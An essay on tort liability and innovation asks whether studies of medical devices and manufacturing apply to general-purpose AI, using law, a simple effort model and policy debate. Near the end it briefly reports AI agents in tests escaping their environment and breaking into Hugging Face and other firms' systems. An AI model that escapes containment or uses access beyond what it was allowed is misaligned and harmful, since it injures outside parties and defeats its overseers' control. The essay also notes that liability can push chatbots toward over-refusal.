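# Does evidence on liability and innovation from older industries apply to general-purpose AI?

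## Liability rules and what it takes for evidence to carry over to AI

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for wrongly harming someone, with or without a contract. It compensates injured people and gives companies a reason to avoid injuring them. It may also change what companies invent. Since the early 1990s, economists have measured this effect in a few industries, including manufacturing and medical devices, by relating research spending and patents to the threat of lawsuits.

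Economists' findings on liability and innovation in older industries now matter to a dispute about AI. American courts are hearing the first large group of injury suits against companies that train general-purpose models, and legislatures are considering which rules should govern them. Opponents of wider liability warn of a chilling effect, a fall in useful innovation caused by fear of lawsuits. Supporters reply that liability changes the direction of innovation by steering firms toward safer technologies. Both sides cite the older industries. A finding carries over, or has what economists call external validity, if it also holds outside the industry where they measured it. Judging whether a finding carries over to AI requires some law, some knowledge of how AI products reach people, and a little algebra.

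### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot built on a model that an AI company trained. A mother asks how much of a common painkiller she may give her six-year-old son. The chatbot answers with an adult dose, she gives it to him, and he suffers liver damage.

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The family would have to show that a careful company would have taken a step, such as testing the model on questions about children's doses, and that this step would have prevented the injury. Courts look to industry standards, expert opinion and safety statutes to decide what care was reasonable (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). If the AI company and the pharmacy both took reasonable care, the family recovers nothing. Under strict liability,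 a company pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. One form of strict liability covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and US courts are reluctant to add activities to this category.

The choice between strict liability and negligence affects what a company will let its chatbot do. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for negligence using the example of a question about medicine doses. A company has substantial control over how freely its model answers such questions. Good answers benefit many people, but the company collects only part of that benefit. If it must pay for every answer that ends in injury, its best option is to make the model refuse far more often than the public would want. Under negligence, it pays only when the decision to answer was unjustified.

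Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, objects that negligence cases depend on identifying a precaution the defendant failed to take. If no known precaution would have prevented a model's unexpected behaviour, he argues, a court has no basis for finding negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and he cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply is convincing where the company knew of the danger or should have, but less so where nobody had reason to look for the fault.

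Under product liability rules, makers and sellers are legally responsible for harm from defective products. The standard varies with the kind of defect, although people often describe product liability as strict.

- **Manufacturing defect.** The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* defines this as a production mistake that leaves a product short of its maker's own specifications. A corrupted file on one server might make that copy of the chatbot misstate doses while every other copy gets them right. Liability is strict. Such cases will probably be rare, because a chatbot's bad behaviour usually runs through the whole product line.
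- **Design defect.** Here the product is dangerous even when built as planned: every copy of the chatbot gives doses without asking the patient's age. Most US courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, according to Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and that test comes close to negligence. California tells jurors to consider how grave and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it had. The family would point to a chatbot that asks for age and weight first.
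- **Warning defect.** The maker failed to tell people about a risk that was not obvious. Perhaps the AI company's tests had shown that the model confuses adult and child doses, and it told nobody. Courts ask whether the company acted reasonably. The duty can continue after the sale, so a company that discovers the confusion a month after launch may have to warn its customers then.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. They have long kept services, and the ideas in books, outside product liability. One federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers had fallen severely ill. In 2025, however, a federal trial court in Florida let such claims proceed over a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sharkey wants courts to ask whether the same mass-produced technology exposes many people to harm. She sees an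 advantage in product liability because courts examine the product and can avoid much of the inquiry into a developer's opaque practices.

Ramakrishnan thinks those practices are often the real issue. Training finds a model's behaviour by automated trial and error, so a dangerous answer may result from inadequate testing rather than any particular design choice. Product liability also covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so it would not cover harm from a stolen model or one that a company runs only for itself. The American Law Institute is preparing guidance for judges, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which was still a draft when the project's advisers met in June 2026.

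For now, negligence is the only one of these rules that clearly applies to AI developers, which complicates any comparison with industries whose firms have been subject to product liability for decades.

### From the developer to the bystander

General-purpose AI means models that can be used for many tasks their developer, the company that trains them, did not choose in advance. The developer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, work through hard problems and refuse some requests. The model behind the pharmacy's chatbot may also write software and operate a web browser. Older, narrow systems each worked in one field, so a model that steered a car could not also diagnose a disease.

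A deployer often stands between the developer and an injured person. The deployer is the company that builds a model into a product or service or runs it for others, which in the example is the pharmacy chain. The mother is the user. Her son is a bystander because he did not type anything into the chatbot, but he can still sue. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, early in the twentieth century, a New York court let people sue a manufacturer with which they had no contract, and the principle came to protect pedestrians as well as drivers.

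It is less clear how blame divides along this chain. The pharmacy might have introduced the dosing error by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the pharmacy's own examples. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay for such a mistake by a deployer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. The usual rule for component suppliers points in the same direction. According to *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective or the process of integrating it caused the harm.

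Sharkey reads the law as stricter. She relies on a case in which the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a bare metal turbine could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, a developer that learns others have modified its model in dangerous ways might have to warn people or build in safeguards.

Users can bear some of the liability too. Galasso and Luo point out that this gives users a reason to take care and to buy safer products. Holding users liable can therefore change what makers develop, even where nobody can sue the makers.

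The developer's power to prevent harm depends heavily on how it releases the model. If the pharmacy uses the model through the developer's online interface, the developer can watch for bad answers, retrain the model or cut off access. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its files, and the developer cannot monitor or retrain those copies or cut off access to them.

### A model of liability and innovation

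In a chapter for a volume on the economics of AI, Galasso and Luo use a simple mathematical model to analyze how liability affects research. A technology earns the firm an expected profit *b* before liability and injures someone with probability *r*. Each injury costs the firm *H* on average. *H* accounts for both the chance that the victim sues and the cost of a suit, including staff time and lost reputation, so it stays above zero even if the firm is fully insured against damages. The firm's liability exposure, or expected cost from lawsuits, is therefore *rH*, and its expected profit is *b* − *rH*.

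The firm already sells an old technology, O, and decides how hard to work on a new one, N. Call its effort *x*. Effort *x* brings success with probability *x* and costs *x*²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. If the research fails, the firm goes on selling O. Its expected payoff is

x(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO·H) − x²/2

A little more effort raises the chance of swapping O's profit for N's, at an added cost of *x*. The firm stops where gain and cost are equal, which gives its best level of effort:

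x∗ = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H

The first bracket is the extra profit from the new technology. The second is the difference in risk, and *H* determines how much that difference counts. If the sum is zero or less, the firm does not pursue the new technology.

Let O be a chatbot that refuses most medical questions, with profit bO = 0.3 and injury probability rO = 0.1. The firm could develop a chatbot that answers them freely, which would earn 0.5 but cause injury with probability 0.3. Or it could develop one that checks every dose against a dosing reference, which would also earn 0.5 but cause injury with probability 0.05. In the last row of the table, the chatbot that answers freely has the same risk but earns 1.0, so bN − bO = 0.7.

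| New technology | bN | rN | Effort at H = 0 | Effort at H = 0.5 | Effort at H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier chatbot | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Safer chatbot | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Riskier, very profitable chatbot | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Without liability, the firm would work equally hard on the riskier and the safer chatbot. Raising *H* to 1 ends work on the riskier one and increases effort on the safer one by a quarter. Whether an industry innovates less overall therefore depends on which ideas its firms have.

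Liability reduces effort on the very profitable chatbot by 0.2, the same as for the ordinary risky one, but the firm still pursues it. The firm would give up only if *H* reached 3.5. Liability thus determines whether projects with modest expected gains go ahead, but only slows those with very large ones. Developers of general-purpose models belong in the bottom row if they expect very large profits, while a small deployer with a thin margin may belong in the top one.

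The formula describes what a firm will do, but not whether the public gains. Because *b* is the firm's profit, an abandoned project may have been worth far more or far less to patients than to its maker.

### When an estimate carries over

A study of an older industry estimates how certain firms responded when *H* changed by a certain amount from a certain starting point. For that estimate to hold in AI, several conditions have to be roughly the same in both industries.

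One is the size of *H*, because the evidence that Galasso and Luo review suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on how heavy the liability is. It therefore matters how much liability AI companies start with. *H* could be small for some harms. For example, van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. *H* could be large where juries award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation meant to punish or deter.

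The formula uses only the average cost, but uncertainty also matters. Galasso and Luo observe that firms generally invest more in research when uncertainty falls, and AI developers do not know whether their systems legally count as products or how each state will treat misuse by third parties. Under negligence, a company can lower its own *H* by taking care, whereas under strict liability, care lowers mainly *r*, so a response measured under one rule may be a poor guide to the response under the other.

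The firm must also be able to pay. A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to cover the harm it might cause. If such a company can lose at most 0.5, it treats an *H* of 1 as 0.5.

The effect of liability also depends on whether a firm can reduce *r*, because liability can encourage safer technology only if the firm knows how to build it. If every new product the firm could develop is riskier than the old one, a higher *H* can only discourage research. AI developers can retrain and monitor their models, but the safeguards remain imperfect and users find ways around them.

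The formula assumes that the firm knows *r* and *H* from the start, but real firms learn both over time through injuries, claims and verdicts. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a tort case can take several years or even decades to reach final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, which leaves other companies without a ruling to learn from.

Writers on AI liability point to four features of the technology that could upset these conditions:

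- **Unequal ability to pay.** Developers range from some of the world's richest companies to startups, and Galasso and Luo warn that insurers may lack the data to cover a young technology. The same lawsuit would weigh very differently on different firms.
- **Fast product cycles.** A developer may have replaced a model several times before a court rules on it, which weakens the lesson of the ruling and keeps *H* uncertain.
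- **Open-ended uses.** A developer cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so it has trouble estimating *r*, let alone reducing it. The difference from older industries may be one of degree, since Galasso and Luo compare AI with polymers, which also found many uses after their first.
- **Harms too large to compensate.** Some AI risks may be uninsurable, meaning that no firm or insurer could pay the compensation. Once damages would exceed everything a company owns, *H* stops growing with the harm, and the company has no further financial reason to prevent a catastrophe ten times worse.

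## What studies of older industries found

In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter wrote that product liability in the United States was extreme and uncertain enough to hold back innovation, and he called for an overhaul. *The Liability Maze* (Huber and Litan, 1991) brought experts together to examine the question in five fields: private aircraft, cars, chemicals, drugs and medicine. The experts did not reach a consensus. They suggested that liability had hampered innovation in many sectors and prompted safety improvements in others, though perhaps fewer than strict regulation would have.

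The contributors relied mostly on surveys and historical case studies, and according to Galasso and Luo, they agreed mainly that data was lacking. Surveys are a weak tool for this question because an executive can easily name a product the company dropped for fear of lawsuits, but may not remember which safety features it added for the same reason.

A few studies with larger samples have appeared since. Economists Alberto Galasso (University of Toronto) and Hong Luo (Harvard) wrote most of them, and nearly all the studies are about medical devices.

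### Research spending and the cost of insurance

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the pioneering study in 1993. They examined large US manufacturers in many industries from 1980 to 1984. They measured liability exposure by the expected cost of product liability insurance, and innovation mainly by research intensity, which is research spending relative to a firm's size.

Viscusi and Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more research when those costs were low or moderate, and with less research only when they were very high. At the sample's average liability cost, they estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. The association was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. They interpreted this difference as a response to lawsuits over design defects, which give firms a reason to redesign their products.

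The finding is only a correlation, because Viscusi and Moore compared firms whose liability costs already differed, without a legal change that raised costs for some firms and not others. Causation could also run in the opposite direction. A firm that does a lot of research launches unfamiliar products, and an insurer may charge more to cover them. A third factor could also raise both research and liability costs. For example, complicated machines need more research than simple goods and may also injure more people. The stronger link with product research does not rule out reverse causation, since insurers would also worry about new products.

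### Damage caps and the demand for safer devices

Economists get closer to cause and effect by studying legal changes that affected some places and not others. They compare the change over time in the affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group, a method called difference-in-differences. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) applied this method to state caps on damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 16 states went from having no cap to having one, and nine others switched between the two more than once.

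Galasso and Luo counted medical device patents by the home state of the first-named inventor. Inventors applied for about 14 percent fewer of these patents while their state had a cap in force (15 percent in Galasso and Luo's later chapter). In a state with the median number of device patents, 28 a year, that meant about four fewer.

These caps lowered what doctors could expect to lose in malpractice cases. They affected inventors because doctors choose devices partly to avoid such cases. Even insured doctors have this motive, since Galasso and Luo cite an estimate that the average physician spends about 11 percent of a forty-year career with a malpractice claim open.

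Galasso and Luo model a doctor's choice of device with the same formula as a firm's profit, *b* − *rH*, but here *b* is the benefit to patients. The example below uses invented numbers for a surgeon.

| Device | Benefit | Risk | Value if a bad outcome costs 1 | Value if it costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Safer but less effective | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
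| Riskier but more effective | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

When liability costs are high, the surgeon buys the safer device even though it does less for patients, but switches to the riskier one when a cap on damages lowers those costs. A cap therefore reduces demand for safer devices and increases demand for riskier ones. The fall in patenting suggests that the first effect was larger.

The pattern across specialties fits this explanation. Surgeons and orthopaedic specialists face roughly a one in five chance of a malpractice claim each year, and caps reduced patenting in both fields by about 17 percent. Galasso and Luo found no clear change in dentistry and optics, where the yearly chance is below 3 percent.

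Practising physicians are customers for devices, but they also appear as inventors on about a fifth of device patents. The estimated fall was twice as large for those patents as for the rest. This may explain why a cap mainly affected inventors in its own state, even though device makers sell across the country.

Other events in the same states could have caused the decline, so the study included several checks. It found no comparable fall in patents on measuring and testing instruments outside medicine. It also looked at the six cap-adopting states with the most earlier device patents, comparing each with a weighted mix of states that never had a cap. The six ended up with 22 to 52 fewer device patents a year than their comparisons. The estimates for Texas and Ohio, which removed their caps, were in the opposite direction. The effect generally took five or six years to become noticeable.

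Galasso and Luo's study does not completely isolate the role of doctors. They attribute the effect to doctors partly because a 1976 federal law shielded device makers from state liability claims, but they later wrote that this shield was unclear until 2008 and never covered devices approved through a simpler review. Most of the caps also applied to torts in general, so they may have reduced some manufacturers' liability too. The results by specialty and for physician inventors still support attributing the effect to doctors.

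Galasso and Luo ranked patents by how often later patents cited them, a rough guide to their value. The losses came in the middle of the ranking, with no statistically detectable loss in the top or bottom fifth. People who favour caps often stress that the best inventions did not suffer, but the study does not show this. The estimate for the top fifth was also negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

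### A radiation scare and the market for safer scanners

Buyers may also demand safer equipment when the law has not changed. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. Staff had misconfigured a CT scanner, a machine that combines X-rays into cross-sectional images. The *New York Times* published more than 20 pieces on this and other radiation accidents within two years, according to Galasso and Luo's Brookings article *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the manufacturers had not broken any of its rules, and courts cleared them of liability.

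*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used the episode to study what firms do when their customers become more worried about a risk. It compared patents on radiation safety, such as ways to control the dose or detect a malfunction, with patents on other features of radiation devices. Safety patenting rose by over 100 percent relative to the other features between 2005–09 and 2010–15. Firms also introduced more new radiation devices, and products that emphasized radiation safety drove the increase.

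Some of the new technology was simple, such as dose displays and alerts for unusually high settings. But all the major CT makers also revived a method of computing images that the industry had shelved long before. The method could cut the dose by as much as 80 to 90 percent in some uses. Before the accidents it had been hard to sell because it was slow and its images looked different from those radiologists had learned to read.

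Hospitals and clinics performed fewer high-radiation procedures, which by itself would have made research less profitable. But they also became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Galasso and Luo conclude that customers had become willing to pay more for safety.

Large companies had an advantage in meeting this demand. The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that large and small firms increased patenting to a similar degree, but large incumbents responded more strongly in launching products and adopting the more radical CT technology. The 2019 version also reports a net increase in new companies entering the industry.

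The size of the patenting effect is uncertain because firms may have moved researchers from image quality to safety, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Comparisons with other technologies gave a similar result. Regulators may also have contributed to the shift, since FDA approval times rose sharply for radiation devices compared with other devices (Galasso and Luo 2020, online appendix).

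The CT study examines fear among customers rather than liability, but it directly measures safer technology. Viscusi and Moore, and later Galasso and Luo in their work on caps, had only inferred that firms were developing it. The conditions in the CT study were also favourable, since a much safer method already existed.

### What happens after people sue

Insurance costs and damage caps reflect the threat of lawsuits. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) examined what happens after a manufacturer is sued. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced 37 multidistrict litigations, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar suits. The litigations comprised 215,483 individual cases, and a typical litigation lasted about seven years.

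Makers of most medical devices that pose more than minimal risk must apply to the FDA before selling them, so applications show when a firm is trying to launch a new device. In product categories that drew lawsuits, a defendant had a 37 percent chance of filing at least one application in a year when no litigation was active. That chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent, during litigation. It also fell by about 6 percentage points for rivals in the same category that were not defendants.

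Galasso and Luo found no decline in applications in neighbouring categories, and defendants' applications rose slightly in more distant parts of the same medical specialty. In the litigated category, applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended. Patenting did not slow at any point and may have increased.

Firms thus seem to have kept inventing while they delayed bringing products to market. One reason is that a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. The timing supports this explanation, because applications dropped soon after the litigation began and stayed low until it ended, however long that took. If firms had only needed time to develop safer devices, launches should have picked up gradually during a long case.

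However, product failures in a category might both attract lawsuits and reduce new launches. The estimate barely changed when Galasso and Luo accounted for injury reports and product recalls, but it shrank to about 10 percentage points when they compared litigated devices with the same firm's most closely related devices.

The study also used an FDA programme that let some manufacturers send certain reports of device problems to a non-public database. The database received 5.8 million reports from 1999 to 2019. Only public reports predicted lawsuits, presumably because lawyers search them for potential cases. The programme therefore created differences in litigation that did not depend only on how dangerous a device was. The resulting estimates again showed fewer launches. Taken literally, though, they imply that litigation lowers the probability of an application by more than 100 percentage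 points, which is impossible. They are useful evidence about the direction of the effect but not about its size.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) provided another test by shielding devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state liability claims. Lawsuits over such devices became less common, and the remaining ones no longer coincided with fewer launches. A separate study, *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020), found that after the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. This is some of the clearest evidence in the device industry that liability had been holding certain products back, though it does not show whether those products were good for patients.

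There are signs that litigation made devices safer. Products that defendants introduced during litigation drew fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. Products introduced afterwards had even better records. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device. If the lawsuits reduced use of the devices, reports would have fallen even if safety had not improved. Lower use alone would not explain the smaller share of serious reports, but doctors might also have stopped using these devices on their sickest patients.

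During litigation, firms devoted a larger share of their patents in the affected fields to safety, as measured by words such as "reliable" or "failure" in titles and abstracts. The share returned to its earlier level when the litigation ended.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers studied different kinds of pressure and measured different outcomes. The table states every result as the effect of more pressure, so it reverses the direction of the findings on damage caps and *Riegel*, which both reduced liability.

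| Source of pressure | Who felt it | What the researchers counted | Effect of more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs | Manufacturers | Research spending | Higher at low and moderate costs, lower at very high costs |
| Malpractice damages | Doctors | Device patents | Higher |
| News of CT overdoses | Hospitals and patients | Safety patents and launches | Higher |
| Mass lawsuits | Device makers | Launches | Lower while the litigation lasts |
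| Mass lawsuits | Device makers | Patents | No slowdown |
| Exposure to state claims before *Riegel* | Device makers | Approvals in high-risk categories | Lower |

The effect of liability on research depends on how much liability firms face, but only Viscusi and Moore estimated the level above which more liability discourages research instead of encouraging it. They based their estimate on insurance costs in American manufacturing four decades ago. None of the device studies identifies such a level, so a legislature cannot use them to judge how much liability is too much.

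The effect of liability on innovation also depends on who bears the cost. A doctor who fears a malpractice claim may buy safer equipment, while a manufacturer in court has a reason to delay a redesign. A supplier may leave the market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that innovation in medical implants fell when lawsuits threatened the companies that supplied materials for them.

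The choice of measure can change the conclusion even within one study. If Galasso and Luo had looked only at patents, they would have missed the main harm from mass litigation, which was delayed launches. Their work on damage caps has a related weakness because it relies on patents, and they found no clear effect when they looked instead at applications for the highest-risk devices.

Galasso and Luo also distinguish the threat of lawsuits from the lawsuits themselves. A firm may do more safety research because it fears litigation, then postpone launches once litigation begins. Lawsuits would not deter anyone if they cost defendants nothing. On this basis, they conclude that current US product liability does not substantially discourage investment in innovation. The evidence supports that conclusion for research on medical devices but is less reassuring about launches, since patients may wait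 seven years or more for a better design that already exists.

None of these researchers measured whether the public was better off, which would require weighing the injuries that liability prevented against the treatments it delayed or eliminated. A count of patents or applications gives the same weight to a minor alteration as to a major advance, unless the researcher also measures quality.

The evidence on startups also has gaps. Viscusi and Moore studied large manufacturers, and the research on mass lawsuits covered leading device firms. The CT study recorded new entrants, but they arrived after a scare had increased demand for safer machines, not after their own liability rose. None of these studies counts the companies that people decided not to start because of liability.

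There is also little evidence on software. It appears in these studies mainly as a component of medical equipment, such as the dose alerts on CT scanners. Medical equipment is subject to ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a firm must meet before or during an activity, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The device studies therefore measure the effect of liability where FDA review already applies. They do not show what liability would do in an industry without a similar regulator.

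Very rare harms are even harder to study this way. The research on mass lawsuits uses data from hundreds of thousands of cases and millions of reports of device problems. No such data exist for a disaster that has never happened, and insurance costs reflect the risk of one only if insurers have thought to include it in their prices.

Galasso and Luo acknowledge that liability may favour safer products at the expense of technologies whose dangers are unfamiliar. They cite a 1999 experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new products were safer on average. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012), Viscusi judged the record of product liability to be mixed and warned that a bias against novel risks would discourage innovation. None of the studies in this group has measured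 how many useful inventions such a bias has prevented.

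## Three readings of the older evidence

People who argue about AI liability draw three lessons from older industries. Some think American liability law did so much damage in the twentieth century that lawmakers should limit it before it reaches AI. Others think liability made products safer and would do the same for AI. A third group doubts that anyone can learn much about AI from industries that already had safety regulators, and wants liability to support safety rules rather than replace them. All three argue mainly from legal history and economic theory, so the studies of research spending, patents and product launches can help test their claims.

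### Liability as a brake on invention

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made a historical case against broad AI liability in two essays in February 2025. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball writes that for most of American history, contracts settled who paid when something went wrong, and tort law filled the gaps. This worked badly once people bought goods from large manufacturers, because a buyer could not negotiate terms with a car company, and an injured person who had been even slightly careless could lose the whole case.

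In the mid-twentieth century, a group of scholars and judges, including Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, wanted companies to pay for injuries so that they would compete to make safer products, while insurance spread the cost. Courts broadened negligence and applied strict liability to products, even where a contract had limited the seller's responsibility. Legislatures and voters had little part in the change.

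Ball calls the result a failure. Malpractice premiums rose by 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Many vaccine makers closed or left the American market. Towns cancelled recreation programmes and removed diving boards because they could not afford or get insurance. New products had a particular problem because insurers had no accident records for them and lawyers could find fault with any unfamiliar design. According to Ball, supporters of AI liability now make the same promises, that companies will compete on safety and insurers will absorb the costs.

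He also objects to juries overruling experts. In 2014 a California groundskeeper was drenched in the weedkiller Roundup and later developed cancer. A jury awarded him $289 million, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical an unlikely cause of cancer. Appeals cut the award to $21 million. By Ball's count, 154,000 further lawsuits have cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion. Expert opinion is more divided than he suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

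Some of the measured results support Ball. His account of vaccines resembles Galasso and Luo's finding that innovation in implants fell when lawsuits threatened the suppliers of materials. Viscusi and Moore also found less research at firms with very high liability costs. But most of Ball's examples are existing services, such as swimming pools and day care, rather than inventions. He also can't separate the effects of liability from those of other changes in the same years. He suggests that liability plausibly contributed to nearly every American decline that began around 1971, yet he notes that new environmental rules arrived around the same time. And he acknowledges that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, so he is weighing visible losses against a benefit of unknown size.

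The history is also stronger evidence against strict liability than against negligence. Ball later corrected his first essay to note that the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance had moved the test for design defects closer to negligence. He suggests that lawmakers look to negligence as the more lenient rule, and it already applies to AI developers.

### The software comparison

Ball's second essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, argues that American innovation has flourished where liability was limited. His examples include Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile-phone towers and social media. The most important is software, which he thinks has been protected by an implicit "liability wall". Developers offer their programs as is and disclaim responsibility in the terms customers accept. Courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical goods but have mostly let them stand for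 software. It is also hard to prove that a program caused a physical injury, or to say what a careful programmer would have done. Ball writes that, with this protection, software became the main driver of American growth for at least two decades.

This comparison is flawed because software differs from other industries in much more than its liability. A firm's exposure can be low because its product rarely injures anyone, even where the law is strict. Suppose a spreadsheet program injures one user in ten million and a medical implant injures one patient in a hundred, and each injury costs the maker $1 million. The exposure is ten cents per user for the spreadsheet and $10,000 per patient for the implant. Even if courts had applied the same strict rule to both products, it would hardly have affected the spreadsheet business.

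Software is also cheap to copy, needs no factory and is easy to fix after sale, so the industry would probably have grown quickly under any liability rule. Isolating the effect of liability would require comparing similar software companies under different rules, and Ball cites no such comparison.

The problem with his other examples is that governments tend to grant waivers to technologies they already want, so a successful technology may have received its waiver because people expected it to succeed. Limited liability also doesn't guarantee growth. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited American nuclear operators' liability, but safety regulation then almost entirely stifled the industry, according to *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024).

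The best case for a waiver may be Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, write that many people credit the law with making the modern internet possible, but that it also let platforms become sources of disinformation and mental health risks for children. Europe soon adopted a similar exemption, so the exemption alone cannot explain why American companies dominate the internet. Ball also points out that Section 230 does not protect software in general.

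Like conventional software, AI costs little to copy, but it may carry a higher risk of injury. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can hurt someone much as a badly labelled drug can.

### Contracts and people who never signed one

Ball does not expect software's protection from liability to last. A federal appeals court let a product liability claim proceed against Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, after people had crashed at high speed. Because judges can extend liability without new legislation, he considers defending the status quo the riskiest course for AI companies.

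He offers two compromises. Developers could accept a regulator, such as an agency modelled on the FDA, in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. Alternatively, an industry or standards body could write down good safety practices, and following them would protect companies from lawsuits. A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance.

Ball's more adventurous proposal returns to contracts. When a business wanted to use an AI agent, the developer's AI would estimate the risks of that particular use and propose terms for sharing them, which the customer's AI would review and negotiate. The developer might promise a florist generous compensation, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk itself. The contract could also set aside money for bystanders. Lawmakers could impose minimum terms, developers would have to publish basic information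 about their models, and participating companies would receive protection from tort claims. Ball says the plan probably could not cover catastrophes on its own.

A reader commenting on the essay objected that Ball had missed the central question of who should pay when a careless developer injures someone with whom it has no contract. Leaving the victim to bear the loss is also a policy choice, and the reader thought it a poor one because the developer is more to blame and could have prevented the harm more easily. The reader also opposed automatic protection for companies that follow industry standards. Under existing law a company can cite its compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that the standards were too weak.

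Ball asked in reply why people were so sure that harm to bystanders was an urgent problem. He thought contracts could deal with some of it, and that debates about AI liability neglected the ordinary risks that businesses face today. He conceded that contracts would not cover catastrophes, or perhaps some rarer injuries to bystanders. Another commenter would leave harm to users to contract law, but saw no way for a contract to protect a victim who has no relationship with the developer.

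The critics have the better argument on this point. The child who received the wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot had no part in any agreement between the pharmacy and the developer. If Ball's shield covered claims like his, two companies could bargain away his right to sue.

Ball's question about urgency was fair in early 2025, but harm to bystanders has since become harder to dismiss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes an investigation that found about 700 agents took part. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests. The victims were not customers in these tests, so no contract for using the agents could have protected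 them. These incidents show that such harm can happen before a developer has sold anything, though they are too few to establish how common it is.

### The burden on small developers

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, worries more about which developers would survive new liability than about the history. In 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, arguing that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He also doubted that judges and state governments had the technical expertise to apply liability consistently while norms about AI were still forming. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) sets out these arguments to answer them.

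Galasso and Luo's formula lends some support to the worry about small developers. It describes a firm that already sells an old product. A startup without one earns nothing if its research fails, so its best level of effort is simply

x∗ = bN − rN·H

The safer chatbot in the earlier example would earn 0.5 and injure someone with probability 0.05. Raising *H* from 0 to 1 increases an established firm's effort from 0.2 to 0.25, because the new chatbot would replace a more dangerous one. The same change lowers a startup's effort from 0.5 to 0.45, because the startup has no existing injuries to avoid. Liability can therefore encourage safety research at an established firm and discourage the same research at a startup. A startup could still benefit if liability made customers willing to pay more for safety, which would raise *b*.

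*The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the related argument that laws like Colorado's would concentrate AI among a few companies, because startups and nonprofits generally cannot afford the lawyers, insurance, testing and audits that large companies can. But much of that cost comes from duties to test and audit, so the argument is as much an objection to regulation as to liability.

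Weil replies that states already share basic negligence principles, and that strict liability would avoid a patchwork entirely because it does not tell companies what precautions to take. That goes too far, because damage caps like those Galasso and Luo studied can make the damages for the same injury vary from state to state even when the liability rule is the same.

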